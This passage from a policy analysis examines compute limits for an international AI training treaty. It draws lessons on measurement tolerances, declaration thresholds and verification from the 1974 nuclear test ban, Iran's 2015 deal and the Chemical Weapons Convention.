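However, a tolerance for measurement error gives developers less room than it appears to. Suppose inspectors allege a violation only above 1.33 × 10^24 FLOP, and their readings scatter by 15 per cent around the true total. A developer that used 1.33 × 10^24 would have a 50 per cent chance of a reading above that level, and one that used 1.2 × 10^24 would have a 24 per cent chance. To keep the chance to 5 per cent, a developer would have to stop at about 1.06 × 10^24, only 6 per cent over the limit.

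This protection depends on the developer not knowing whether the reading will be too high or too low. If inspectors always assumed a utilisation of 40 per cent and the developer had achieved 50, they would estimate a run of 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP at 8.4 × 10^23. A developer that knew this could plan to exceed the limit by more than the tolerance. This is another reason to measure utilisation during each run.

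The treaty should apply the limit to the true total, and the tolerance only to the evidence that a state needs before it can allege a violation. If the developer's own logs showed 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, the run would be illegal, even though an outside estimate of the same total would not be enough to prove it. Engineers and whistleblowers could then expose a deliberate excess within the tolerance, and a company could not tell its staff that such a run was lawful.

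Some police forces have kept their speed camera tolerances secret to stop drivers from exploiting them. When Auto Express surveyed forces in 2019 for *UK speed camera tolerances revealed*, several refused to disclose their thresholds, saying that drivers would speed if they knew them. Most of the forces that disclosed theirs gave 10 per cent plus 2 mph, so drivers could probably have guessed the others.

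Secrecy would work even less well in a treaty. The states enforcing the limit would also be subject to it, so they would all know the tolerance, and their developers might soon know it too. If each state had its own secret tolerance, a government accused over a run of 1.2 × 10^24 could reasonably ask whether its accuser had ignored an ally's run of the same size. Developers also can't rely on a safe harbour unless they know its limits. It would be better to publish the tolerance but make it hard to predict which runs inspectors will check most thoroughly.

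Graded consequences are a more promising reply. Kleven and Waseem's taxpayers clustered because a small increase in income caused a large jump in tax. If the response to a reading became gradually more serious, from additional questions to a full replay of parts of the run, a developer would gain less by stopping just below any one point. The British guidance does this to some extent, moving from courses to fines to court. But its first step still created the pseudo speed limit, because most drivers expect no consequences below it. A treaty's first consequence should therefore begin at or below the legal limit and be mild enough that officials would apply it.

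Negotiators can also set the legal limit well below the level they consider dangerous, so that runs within the tolerance are still safe. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 partly for this reason. The gap has to be larger than the tolerance, because a run that exceeds the tolerance may still produce a reading within it. With a 15 per cent error, a run would need to reach about 1.76 × 10^24 FLOP before inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of getting a reading above 1.33 × 10^24. If the parties thought danger began at 3 × 10^24, for example, the limit should be no higher than 1.7 × 10^24. With a 5 per cent error, it could be about 2.5 × 10^24, so better measurement would let the parties permit more training at the same level of safety.

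### Does precision matter on a scale of tens?

If compute thresholds work on a scale of factors of ten, as Erben and colleagues argue, negotiators could choose a generous tolerance and would not need to settle whether utilisation was 40 or 48 per cent.

Nobody knows to within a third how much compute is dangerous, so a run of 1.33 × 10^24 FLOP is unlikely to be a disaster if one of 10^24 is safe. At the threefold yearly improvement in training methods that Scher and colleagues cite, a third more compute is worth about three months of progress. On the curve that Donaghy and colleagues fitted to their small model, a third more training data would reduce the model's prediction error by only about 1.4 per cent.

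The argument is a good reason to accept guarded rejection, since letting some small violations go unpunished reduces safety only a little. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted something similar when they agreed to tolerate occasional slight breaches of their limit on nuclear tests. But a treaty would still need an exact threshold. If it allowed "minor" excesses without defining them, governments would argue about whether 20 per cent was minor instead of whether a run had reached 10^24. The tolerance also has an exact limit, but a reading just above 1.33 × 10^24 is strong evidence of a violation, unlike a reading just above 10^24, which is almost as likely to come from a run below the threshold as from one above it.

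An excess of a third is also small only if negotiators allow it once. If they kept raising the limit by a third because each increase seemed harmless, it would rise almost tenfold in eight steps. A fixed tolerance prevents this, provided that nobody later treats its upper edge as the new limit and adds a further tolerance to it.

Rivals may also care about differences that have little effect on safety. If one state kept its runs to 0.80 × 10^24 FLOP to be sure of the safe harbour, while another used the whole tolerance up to 1.33 × 10^24, the second would have about 66 per cent more compute for each model, equivalent to between five and six months of progress in methods. The first state might well regret its caution, and states would stop aiming for the safe harbour. Inspectors could reduce this advantage by measuring more accurately, which would raise the safe harbour and lower the violation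 threshold.

Finally, a tolerance for measurement error can't fix a vague counting rule. The OIML guide applies only to quantities defined precisely enough to have essentially one true value, and it assumes that the measurer has already corrected any significant known bias. Training compute meets neither condition if the parties disagree about what to include. Counting recomputed activations can raise a total by a third, which would use up the whole tolerance even with no measurement error. Counting the teacher model's training would more than quadruple the example run's total, an increase too large for any reasonable tolerance to cover.

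## How did nuclear treaties handle amounts close to a limit?

Two nuclear agreements led to long disputes about amounts near a numerical limit. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited the size of underground nuclear tests, and for over a decade the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how large the Soviet tests were. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's stocks of certain materials, and everyone accepted the measurements but disagreed about what the limits meant and which material counted.

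### The 150-kiloton limit

The yield of a nuclear explosion is the energy it releases, measured in kilotons. One kiloton was originally the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. The 1974 treaty banned underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

According to Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, negotiators left the limit blank in the draft of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty for President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to fill in at their summit. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of the three limits. Van der Vink and Paine think 150 was chosen because it interfered least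 with the American weapons programme.

The limit did not take effect until 1976. In the meantime, the United States tested new warheads at roughly two to seven times the limit and assumed that the Soviet Union had done the same. This made a small excess after 1976 less valuable.

A companion treaty signed in 1976 covered "peaceful" explosions, such as those for digging canals, so that neither side could avoid the limit by relabelling a weapon test. It allowed up to 150 kilotons for each explosion and 1,500 kilotons for a group set off together, a combined limit of a type that the MIRI draft lacks.

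### From magnitude to yield

An underground explosion sends out seismic waves, as an earthquake does. Analysts measure the height of the waves at many stations, correct for distance and calculate a magnitude. This is a logarithm, so one extra unit means waves ten times as high. They then work out the yield from a formula:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for geology

Analysts find A and B from explosions whose yields they already know. The United States had such data from its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, but not from the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains why the missing data mattered. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy of P waves, the first waves to arrive at a distant station.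 The rock beneath Kazakhstan is cold and solid, and transmits them well. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore produced P waves about twice as high as the same explosion in Nevada, a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units.

The Americans had known about this problem since at least 1965, when they set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, where the rock also transmits P waves well. The Nevada formula put its yield at 300 kilotons. At that ratio, a legal 150-kiloton test would look like one of about 560 kilotons.

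Even with the right correction, some random error remained. American officials usually described their estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that the true yield would be between half and twice the estimate in 95 cases out of 100. The Office of Technology Assessment thought newer methods could reduce the factor to about 1.5. Calibrating the Soviet site, by measuring explosions of known yield there, could reduce it to 1.3. The table applies these factors to a reading exactly at the limit and gives the equivalent for compute.

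| Uncertainty factor | Likely yield for a reading of 150 kilotons | Likely total for a reading of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75 to 300 | 0.50 to 2.0 × 10^24 |
| 1.5 | 100 to 225 | 0.67 to 1.5 × 10^24 |
| 1.3 | 115 to 195 | 0.77 to 1.3 × 10^24 |

The newer methods combined several kinds of seismic measurement. In Nevada, P waves alone gave an uncertainty factor of 1.45, two other measures gave 1.74 and 2.13, and all three together gave 1.33. A factor of 1.3 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 13 per cent, so the best estimates of yield were about as precise as the compute readings in the earlier examples, which scattered by 15 per cent.

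### Slight, unintended breaches

Weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the negotiators expected some tests to exceed the limit by accident. When the US government sent the treaty to the Senate in July 1976, it included an understanding between the two sides. Both would make every effort to comply, but they agreed that:

- "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation;
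- such breaches would nevertheless be "a cause for concern", and either side could ask for consultations about them.

This became known as the "whoops" clause. It doesn't define "slight" or specify how to establish what the tester intended. More importantly, it covers a bomb that turns out larger than planned, but not a disagreement about how large it was. If one state measured its own test at 145 kilotons and the other estimated 200, the clause provided only for consultations.

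The Office of Technology Assessment compared the problem to speed enforcement in the United States, where police would be sure to ticket a driver in a 55 mph zone only above 65 mph. By that standard, the estimated yield would have to reach 180 to 190 kilotons before a government could conclude that a violation was likely. The two governments never agreed on such a figure.

### Accusations of cheating

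As soon as the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration later protested in private, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction for geology, but they recommended only about half the correction the data suggested because they wanted to avoid underestimating Soviet tests.

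If geology made yields look 3.75 times too high, as in Alaska, applying half the correction would still leave them 1.9 times too high, so a 150-kiloton test would look like a 290-kiloton one. The reviewers had let caution affect the measurement. A state that is afraid of missing violations can investigate at a lower reading, but it should still calculate each reading as accurately as it can. Otherwise, officials who see only the final figure may mistake a deliberately high estimate for the most likely one.

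Van der Vink and Paine write that American governments repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations from 1981 to 1990 because those governments had not correctly adjusted their yield estimates for geology. Evernden and Marsh gave a similar explanation in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987). The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 might have best estimates above the limit, depending on the method used to estimate yield. The same method put about as many American tests above it.

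Even a state that never exceeded the 150-kiloton limit could have produced alarmingly high readings. If it conducted 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons and the uncertainty was a factor of two, there was a 92 per cent chance that at least one would be measured at 225 kilotons or more.

The seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues estimated the yields of the six largest Kazakhstan tests from 1976 to 1986. From P waves alone, the average was 152.7 kilotons and the highest was 176. Adding surface waves, where available, lowered the average to 149.7 and the highest to 161. The two averages are not independent, because Sykes and colleagues had set the correction for geology to make the P waves consistent with the surface waves. The estimates look as if the state tested up to the limit and stopped there, but a smaller correction would have put more of the tests over the limit.

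The accusers also pointed out that the largest Kazakhstan tests became much larger about two years after the signing. If the earlier tests had been at the limit, the later ones must have been above it. The Office of Technology Assessment reported other possible explanations, including a Soviet decision to move large tests from the Arctic to Kazakhstan. It concluded that the overall pattern was consistent with a 150-kiloton limit.

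Better data could have settled much of this. The original protocol required each side to give the other the yields of two calibration tests for each geologically distinct area, but only after ratification. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* explains that the Reagan administration would not ratify without better verification. The Senate also hesitated, partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately. As a result, the calibration data did not arrive until 1988. Even then, the protocol gave neither side a way to check the other's declared yields.

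Some officials treated uncertainty as evidence of cheating. In 1988 the director of the American arms control agency told Congress that violations were likely because the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. Defence Department witnesses warned that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. A 300-kiloton test had less than a one in 40 chance of being measured at 150 or below, and the chance of this happening with two such tests was about one in 1,600. These odds assume that the errors were random. If the correction for geology was too large, every Soviet test would look smaller than it was, so the size of the correction mattered a great deal.

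The American government also began to demand more accurate measurements. In 1974 it considered accuracy within a factor of two good enough. By the late 1980s it wanted a factor of 1.3, the accuracy it claimed for an on-site method it was promoting. Van der Vink and Paine, who favour a complete ban on nuclear tests, argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations prolonged the argument over measurement to avoid negotiating such a ban. They cite a Pentagon official who said much the same after leaving office. If they are right, better instruments alone could not have ended the dispute.

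### The joint experiment and the 1990 protocol

The on-site method was called CORRTEX. Engineers lowered a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up. They estimated the yield from how fast it shortened. Near the limit, an error of one metre in the distance between cable and bomb would change the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismic methods could do about as well once the Soviet site had been calibrated.

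In 1987 specialists from the two countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats. The two sides decided to settle the matter by testing their methods together (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Joint Verification Experiment*). Each would set off an explosion at its own site and let the other measure it. They did so in Nevada on 17 August 1988 (statement held by the Reagan Library, 1988) and in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

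The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX had measured the American test in Nevada at between 155 and 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140. American officials insisted that the test was legal, and they may well have been right, since 163 is within a factor of 1.3 of 140. But Soviet officials could have used the same defence for most of the tests that the US government had called likely violations. After the second explosion, the US government still announced that the experiments had demonstrated CORRTEX's effectiveness, according to another statement in the Reagan Library (1988).

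In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped describing violations as likely and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. In June the two countries signed a new protocol whose duties began well below the 150-kiloton limit. A state had to give notice of any test planned above 35 kilotons and let the other side inspect the site. For tests planned above 50 kilotons, the other side could also measure the yield, using cables near the bomb or seismic stations inside the testing country. Foreign inspectors would therefore already be present at any test close to the limit, without anyone having to make an accusation.

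The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990. The Soviet Union conducted its last test in October, before the treaty entered into force in December, so the Americans never used the new protocol on a Soviet test.

The joint experiment and the exchange of data gave both sides evidence they had lacked for 12 years. Relations between them were also improving rapidly, which made accusations less politically useful. The evidence and the better relations probably both helped end the dispute, but it is unclear which mattered more, and no neutral body ever ruled on the old charges.

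### Iran's heavy water

Under the 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. One limit was on heavy water, which is used in some reactors whose spent fuel can provide plutonium for weapons. AFP's *UN watchdog chides Iran on nuclear deal* explains that the deal put Iran's "needs" at 130 tonnes and required that any excess be "made available for export".

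Iran's stock passed 130 tonnes twice in 2016. It reached 130.9 tonnes in February, according to Reuters (2016). On 8 November the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2016) verified 130.1 tonnes, less than a tenth of a per cent over the limit. This should not have surprised Iran. The agency had verified two weeks earlier that the stock had reached the limit, and its director general, Yukiya Amano, had raised the matter with an Iranian vice-president on 2 November.

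The disagreement was about what the 130 tonnes meant, which measuring to the nearest hundred kilograms couldn't settle. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Fourth Iran Deal Report* (2016) calls the excess a violation with no good excuse, since heavy water is not radioactive and Iran could have tipped some into a river. Murphy (2016), in the Reuters report *Iran once again exceeds a nuclear deal limit*, calls it a "soft limit". The deal's wording gives some support to this milder view, because it estimates Iran's needs and requires Iran to export any excess, but does not plainly ban it from ever holding 130.1 tonnes.

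Iran ended the episode by removing the excess. It offered to send five tonnes abroad and then another six, and by 13 November the IAEA had sealed all 11 tonnes for shipment (IAEA, 2016). That was about 110 times the amount over the limit. In his introductory statement to the Board of Governors, IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano (2016) said that Iran had exceeded 130 tonnes for the second time and that such situations should not recur.

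Exporting the surplus worked well for correcting one excess, but the obligation to do so gave Iran little reason to stop at 129 tonnes. In November 2019 the IAEA (2019) verified 131.5 tonnes. By then the United States had left the deal and Iran was openly exceeding other limits, so the third excess was part of a much larger dispute.

### Which uranium counted

The deal also limited Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kilograms for 15 years. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes this as a limit on uranium hexafluoride, a compound used in enrichment. Since 300 kilograms of the compound contains about 203 kilograms of uranium, anyone who compared a weight of pure uranium with the 300-kilogram limit would greatly overestimate how much more Iran could stockpile.

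It was harder to decide whether to count uranium that Iran could not easily use. When the parties reached the deal, Iran had more than 100 kilograms of waste containing low-enriched uranium, according to RFE/RL's *Iran, World Powers Release Restricted Nuclear Documents* (2016). The Joint Commission, which the parties had set up to settle questions about carrying out the deal, classed the uranium in the remaining waste as "unrecoverable" and left it out of the total.

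In January 2017 the Joint Commission (2017) made a similar decision about uranium stuck in equipment at a uranium powder plant. It would not count toward the limit as long as Iran did not, for 15 years from the start of the deal, build or operate a facility that could recover it. Iran had recently come close to the limit, but Ynetnews reported that these exclusions left its stock at roughly half the limit.

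The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comment on New Joint Commission Decision to Address Iran's Hold Up Material* objected that Iran might still be able to recover the uranium if it built a suitable facility. That may be true, but the commission had made the exemption depend on Iran not building one. Inspectors can look for such a facility much more easily than they can prove that recovery is impossible.

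The commission handled publicity less well. It kept its early decisions, including some from January 2016, confidential until that December. The parties then released eight documents through the IAEA's *Communication Dated 21 December 2016 to the Agency* (2016) to counter suspicions that Iran was cheating. A rule that excludes material from a total will look like a secret favour if outsiders learn about it only after the total has fallen.

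### What carries over to compute

Analysts could easily repeat the mistake over Kazakhstan's geology with compute if they assumed that another country's clusters achieved the same utilisation as their own.

Governments could guard against this with their own version of the joint experiment. Each would host a training run of known size on a typical cluster and let the other measure it. They should do this before the limit takes effect, so that the treaty is not delayed for lack of data that they would exchange only once it was in force. They would also have to repeat the experiment, because new chips and training software could make a calibration out of date within a year or two, whereas the rock beneath a nuclear test site hardly changes.

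The Office of Technology Assessment noted that calibrating the Soviet test site would also improve estimates of past tests, because the seismic records still existed. Developers should likewise have to keep their original logs and meter readings, so that a council can recalculate a disputed total if it later finds that the counting method was biased.

A single high reading is weak evidence of a violation when many runs are close to the limit. If developers carried out 20 runs of exactly 10^24 FLOP and the readings scattered by 15 per cent, the chance that at least one reading would exceed the violation threshold of 1.33 × 10^24 suggested earlier would be about one in four. An arbitrator should therefore consider all of a developer's runs, as American seismologists did with Soviet tests.

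The greatest difference is that an explosion is a single physical event, which foreign stations can detect whether or not the host cooperates. Its energy does not depend on why anyone set it off. Yield still needed a definition. Scientists fixed the kiloton at 10^12 calories because the energy of TNT varies. They count only energy released promptly, but "promptly" has no generally accepted definition. The Office of Technology Assessment expected this ambiguity to cause only slight differences between the two countries' figures. By contrast, different counting rules gave totals from 8.4 × 10^23 to 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP for the example run and its synthetic data.

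A joint experiment could show whether inspectors had counted a cluster's operations correctly, but not whether a teacher model's training belongs in the total. The Joint Commission is a better precedent for questions about what to include. A similar body for compute could publish decisions about doubtful items and attach conditions to them. For example, it might leave an abandoned run out of a later model's total if the developer never trained from the run's checkpoints. That condition would be harder to enforce than the uranium decision, because a copied checkpoint is much easier to hide than a recovery plant.

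The nuclear remedies for a small excess are also less useful for compute. Iran could ship its surplus abroad, but a developer can't remove operations from a trained model. The allowance for unintended breaches made sense for nuclear tests because nobody can stop an explosion halfway. A developer can stop a training run at any step, so if it knows the running total, it has much less excuse for going over the limit by accident.

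## Which runs below the limit should be declared?

The 1990 protocol on nuclear testing allowed foreign inspectors at tests well below the 150-kiloton limit. A compute treaty can also cover activity below its limit by setting a declaration band, a range of legal runs that developers must report in advance. In the MIRI draft, the band extends from 10^22 FLOP to the limit of 10^24 FLOP.

### What a declaration achieves

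A declaration puts a run on record while it is still far from the limit. The example run would pass 10^22 FLOP within hours but take about 28 days to reach 10^24. Inspectors who knew about the run from the start would have four weeks to measure it.

The duty to declare also makes secret training easier to prove. Suppose a rival estimates from outside that an undeclared run used 5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, the total is between 1.7 × 10^23 and 1.5 × 10^24, so the rival can't prove that the run broke the limit. But even the lowest figure is 17 times the declaration threshold, so the rival can prove that the run should have been declared without settling the utilisation or whether rollbacks count. It only has to show that the chips were training a model, which power readings can show fairly well.

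A duty to declare runs below the limit works only if failing to declare is itself an offence. The MIRI draft presumes that unauthorised development "in violation of the limits" in its article on training has a forbidden aim, but a lawyer could argue that a reporting duty is not a limit. A treaty should name the offence and give it its own penalty.

Finally, a declaration gives inspectors a baseline to compare the run against. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report the chips for each phase, the expected utilisation and number format, the shortest and longest planned duration, and the assumptions behind the estimate. If the example run's developer had declared 24 days at 40 per cent utilisation and the cluster had still been training at that rate on day 30, the run's total would have reached 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP, but inspectors would have asked for an explanation well before then.

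### The MIRI draft's band

The draft by Scher and colleagues requires the state to give notice of each run in the band and to give officials access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must also approve the run in writing. Once training starts, officials may pause a run that shows worrying capabilities. They would also evaluate models from the band to learn how capable models of that size are becoming and whether to lower the thresholds.

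Scher and colleagues would let developers train below 10^22 FLOP without oversight. They argue that hobbyists would not cross this threshold by accident and that models of this size have so far appeared innocuous. The threshold also fits their hardware rule, which lets clusters of up to 16 H100s or equivalent chips stay outside monitored facilities.

Their estimate that such a cluster needs about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24 is correct, but it depends on the number format and the utilisation:

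| Cluster equivalent to 16 H100s | Time to 10^22 | Time to 10^23 | Time to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 8-bit, 50% (the draft's assumption) | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 4-bit, 50%, on newer chips | 3.7 days | 37 days | 1 year |

The last row assumes chips that work four times as fast in 4-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic. The draft rates a chip by its speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, so these chips would rate no higher than H100s.

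A training run that takes two years would probably deter most developers. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly improvement in methods, and at that rate a developer who waited two years could train an equally capable model with a ninth of the compute. But an unmonitored cluster could reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days. Scher and colleagues suggest officials might reduce the permitted cluster to eight H100s, which would double that time to about five months.

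Ten small clusters working together could reach 10^24 in the same 73 days. The draft forbids linking them, but *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that better methods of distributed training could make such rules harder to enforce, and suggests limiting the memory or size of unmonitored clusters.

Scher and colleagues don't explain why the band should span a factor of 100. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Three of them, including theirs, combine a ban with a lower threshold for licensing or monitoring. The lower threshold is a hundredth of the limit in all three, even though the other two set the limit at 10^27 FLOP. The factor of 100 therefore looks more like a convention than a calculated value.

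### Thresholds for chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a more finely graded system. It sorts chemicals into three schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. Its Verification Annex sets one yearly quantity above which a state must declare a plant and, for most chemicals, a higher one above which inspectors may routinely visit:

| Chemical | Declaration above | Routine inspection above |
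|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 agents such as sarin, made for research or medicine | 100 grams | 100 grams |
| BZ, an incapacitating agent (Schedule 2) | 1 kilogram | 10 kilograms |
| Other toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 | 100 kilograms | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2 precursors, such as thiodiglycol, used in making mustard gas and inks | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 chemicals such as phosgene, which industry makes in bulk | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

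A compute treaty could follow the Convention in separating the duty to declare from the duty to accept inspection. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the quantity that triggers inspection is ten times the quantity that triggers declaration. The MIRI draft, by contrast, requires on-site inspectors for every run that must be reported, even one that uses a hundredth of the limit. The Convention also sets lower quantities for more dangerous chemicals. A compute treaty could similarly set a lower threshold for further training of a powerful existing model than for training a new one from scratch.

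The Convention's declaration thresholds apply to the total a plant handles in a year, so splitting production into small batches doesn't avoid a declaration. If the compute threshold likewise applied to all the training a set of weights receives in a year, developers couldn't avoid a declaration by splitting a run.

The rules on low concentrations deal with a similar problem. States generally need not declare weak mixtures unless the chemical is easy enough to recover, and the total weight large enough, to pose a risk. States did not agree on figures for the toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 until 2009. Mixtures containing up to 1 per cent of these chemicals are exempt, but those containing between 1 and 10 per cent are exempt only if the plant's yearly amount is below the quantity that triggers inspections. For Schedule 2 precursors and Schedule 3 chemicals, the exemption covers mixtures of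 up to 30 per cent.

A plant can't hide a large quantity of the more toxic chemicals by diluting it moderately. Small training runs pose a comparable risk if a developer can later merge their weights, which is far easier than purifying a chemical. A treaty could exempt small runs only while the combined compute of all the runs a developer intends to merge stays below the threshold.

### How wide should the band be?

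The declaration band is wide enough if every run that might end above the limit has to be declared before it starts. Negotiators can find the highest safe declaration threshold by dividing the limit by three factors: the error in the developer's forecast, the amount by which a run may exceed its plan, and the error in the inspectors' measurement.

*Thomson* (2026), a developer's technical report, shows how wrong a forecast could be. The developer's largest model took about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, based on utilisation measured while training a smaller model. According to the report, this is 2.2 times the figure from a "conservative" assumption of 30 per cent utilisation, so a developer who relied on that assumption would have forecast only 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP. A low assumption may be cautious when a developer is planning how long a run will take, but not when the aim is to stay under a limit, because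 it can underestimate the compute used.

Suppose that developers may also train for up to 50 per cent longer than planned, because of rollbacks or because the model is still improving. With a 15 per cent measurement error, the margin that inspectors need to prove a violation adds a factor of 1.33. Together the three factors come to 2.2 × 1.5 × 1.33, or about 4.4. The highest safe declaration thresholds are then:

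- 10^24 ÷ 4.4, or about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP, for pre-training;
- 10^23 ÷ 4.4, or about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, for post-training.

The draft's threshold of 10^22 is therefore about right for post-training. For pre-training, 10^23 would be low enough if the treaty adds up the compute of successive runs on the same weights.

*Thomson* also suggests that inspectors could clear many runs in the band with little effort. Training its largest model took about 88,000 chip-hours on Nvidia B200s. Even at full utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, those chips could have performed at most 7.1 × 10^23 operations, so an inspector who could confirm the chip-hours and the number format would not need to know the utilisation.

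### How many runs would inspectors face?

A lower threshold covers more runs, and inspectors can check only a limited number. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used Epoch AI's database of notable models to forecast how many released models will exceed various thresholds. Their median forecast for models above 10^25 FLOP was 45 by the end of 2025, 77 by the end of 2026 and 165 by the end of 2028.

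Early evidence supports the forecast. Kumar and Manning's method gave 23 models for the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had counted 24, though they had helped the method by supplying the size of that year's largest model. By mid-April 2025, Epoch AI's count had reached 30. At a pace of six models in three and a half months, the count would reach about 45 by the end of the year, which matches the forecast's median. Epoch AI reported that all six had come out within two months. At that pace the count would reach about 55, which is within the forecast's 90 per cent range of 32 to 64.

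The method also reproduces the count of 54 models above 10^23 FLOP at the end of 2023. This is weaker evidence, because Kumar and Manning had fitted the method to data from those years. A forecast by Erben and colleagues, also based on Epoch AI's data, shows how uncertain such projections can be. Its estimates of the number of models above 10^25 FLOP on three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, which is too wide a range for deciding how many inspectors to hire.

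Forecasts for the declaration band are even less certain, because the database leaves out most small models. It gained 14 models between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP in 2023. Suppose the true number of runs in that range is ten times higher, or 140 a year, once unreleased models and post-training are included. One adjustment that Kumar and Manning try for missing small models implies that each tenfold range of compute contains about 2.5 times as many models as the next range up. On that basis, there would be another 350 runs a year between 10^22 and 10^23, for a total of 490 in the whole band.

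If the United States and China had 40 joint inspection teams, and each run occupied a team for six weeks, the teams could handle about 350 runs a year. They could attend all 140 of the larger runs and about 60 per cent of the smaller ones. If the number of runs doubled, they could still attend all the larger ones but only a tenth of the smaller ones. A ban would add to the larger group, because developers who would otherwise have trained above 10^24 would train just below it.

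Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that regulators with limited capacity can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That makes sense for studying the most capable models, but treaty inspectors also need to know about runs that could grow to exceed the treaty's limit. It would be better to keep the declaration threshold at 10^22 FLOP and require inspectors' approval only above 10^23. Inspectors could visit a random sample of the smaller runs, giving priority to post-training runs because they are closer to their own limit.

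### When should a developer declare a run?

Under EU law, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will meet it, according to the Commission's *Article 52*, an official online text of the rule. The rule is based on the assumption that developers know early whether a model will meet the threshold. According to a passage in the AI Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, training takes considerable planning, including the upfront allocation of computing resources.

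Erben and colleagues examine when a developer can reasonably be said to know:

- 3 to 12 months before training, it plans the infrastructure, but the total is very uncertain;
- 1 to 3 months before, it has a rough design and an approximate amount of data;
- 2 to 6 weeks before, small-scale experiments make the estimate more reliable;
- days to 2 weeks before, it commits the chips and settles the configuration.

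The study recommends notification when the developer commits the chips, because by then the developer is confident of the total but has not yet used most of the compute. Its timing is inconsistent, however. Elsewhere it places that confidence one to three weeks before training, and the decision to allocate compute three to four weeks before.

The difference could determine whether the notice arrives before the run begins. Suppose a developer learns five days before training that a run will cross the threshold, and takes the full two weeks to report it. The notice arrives nine days into the run, when the example run's cluster has already performed 3.2 × 10^23 operations. That may be acceptable under the EU's law, because the provider can still assess the model's risks before releasing it. Under a ban, inspectors would have missed a third of the compute needed to reach the limit.

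The MIRI draft avoids this by requiring the report and the approval before training starts. But it doesn't specify how early the report must arrive or how quickly inspectors must answer. If the example run's cluster stood idle for two weeks while inspectors examined the code and 7 trillion tokens of data, the developer would lose 344,000 chip-hours, more than half of what the whole run needed.

A treaty could avoid most of this waste with a two-part declaration. About six weeks before training, the developer would report the chips, the dates and the most compute the run might use. It would hand over the code and data as soon as they were ready, and inspectors would have a fixed time to decide. The early figures would often be wrong, so the treaty should not penalize errors that the developer corrects before the run.

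Plans also change during training, but the draft does not explicitly require developers to revise their estimate of the total. A treaty could require them to report a new estimate whenever it rises by more than 10 per cent. In the example run, repeating the faulty segment would raise the total by 6 per cent, which would not require a report, but adding the reinforcement learning would bring the increase to 11 per cent, which would. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly requires states to declare any newly planned Schedule 2 activity at least five days before it begins.

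None of these deadlines suits a developer that trains one model continuously. Erben and colleagues suggest that such a developer give notice when it commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a defined period.

### Trade secrets and small developers

The strongest objection to the MIRI draft's procedure is that a company would have to show its code and data to inspectors from a rival state. To limit this risk, Scher and colleagues propose supervised access for officials, a log of what they look at, and a ban on inspectors taking data or storage devices out of the building. These measures wouldn't stop an expert from remembering an unusual training method.

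Scher and colleagues could reply that their draft allows only approved techniques above 10^22 FLOP, so a legal run should contain few secret methods. That is a reasonable answer for code but not for data, which may be the most valuable thing a company owns. Separating declaration from approval would help more, because a report on a smaller run needs to include only the chips, dates and estimated total compute. Companies sometimes publish such details anyway. Erben and colleagues cite Meta's paper on Llama 3 as an example of the documentation they want, although the paper did not fully describe the training data.

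Under the draft, either country's inspectors can withhold approval without giving a reason, and they could abuse this power to hold back a competitor's product. The draft lets officials create a presumption of approval for activities they consider safe, such as medical technology. A treaty could go further and let any run below 10^23 FLOP begin after two weeks unless an inspector objects in writing.

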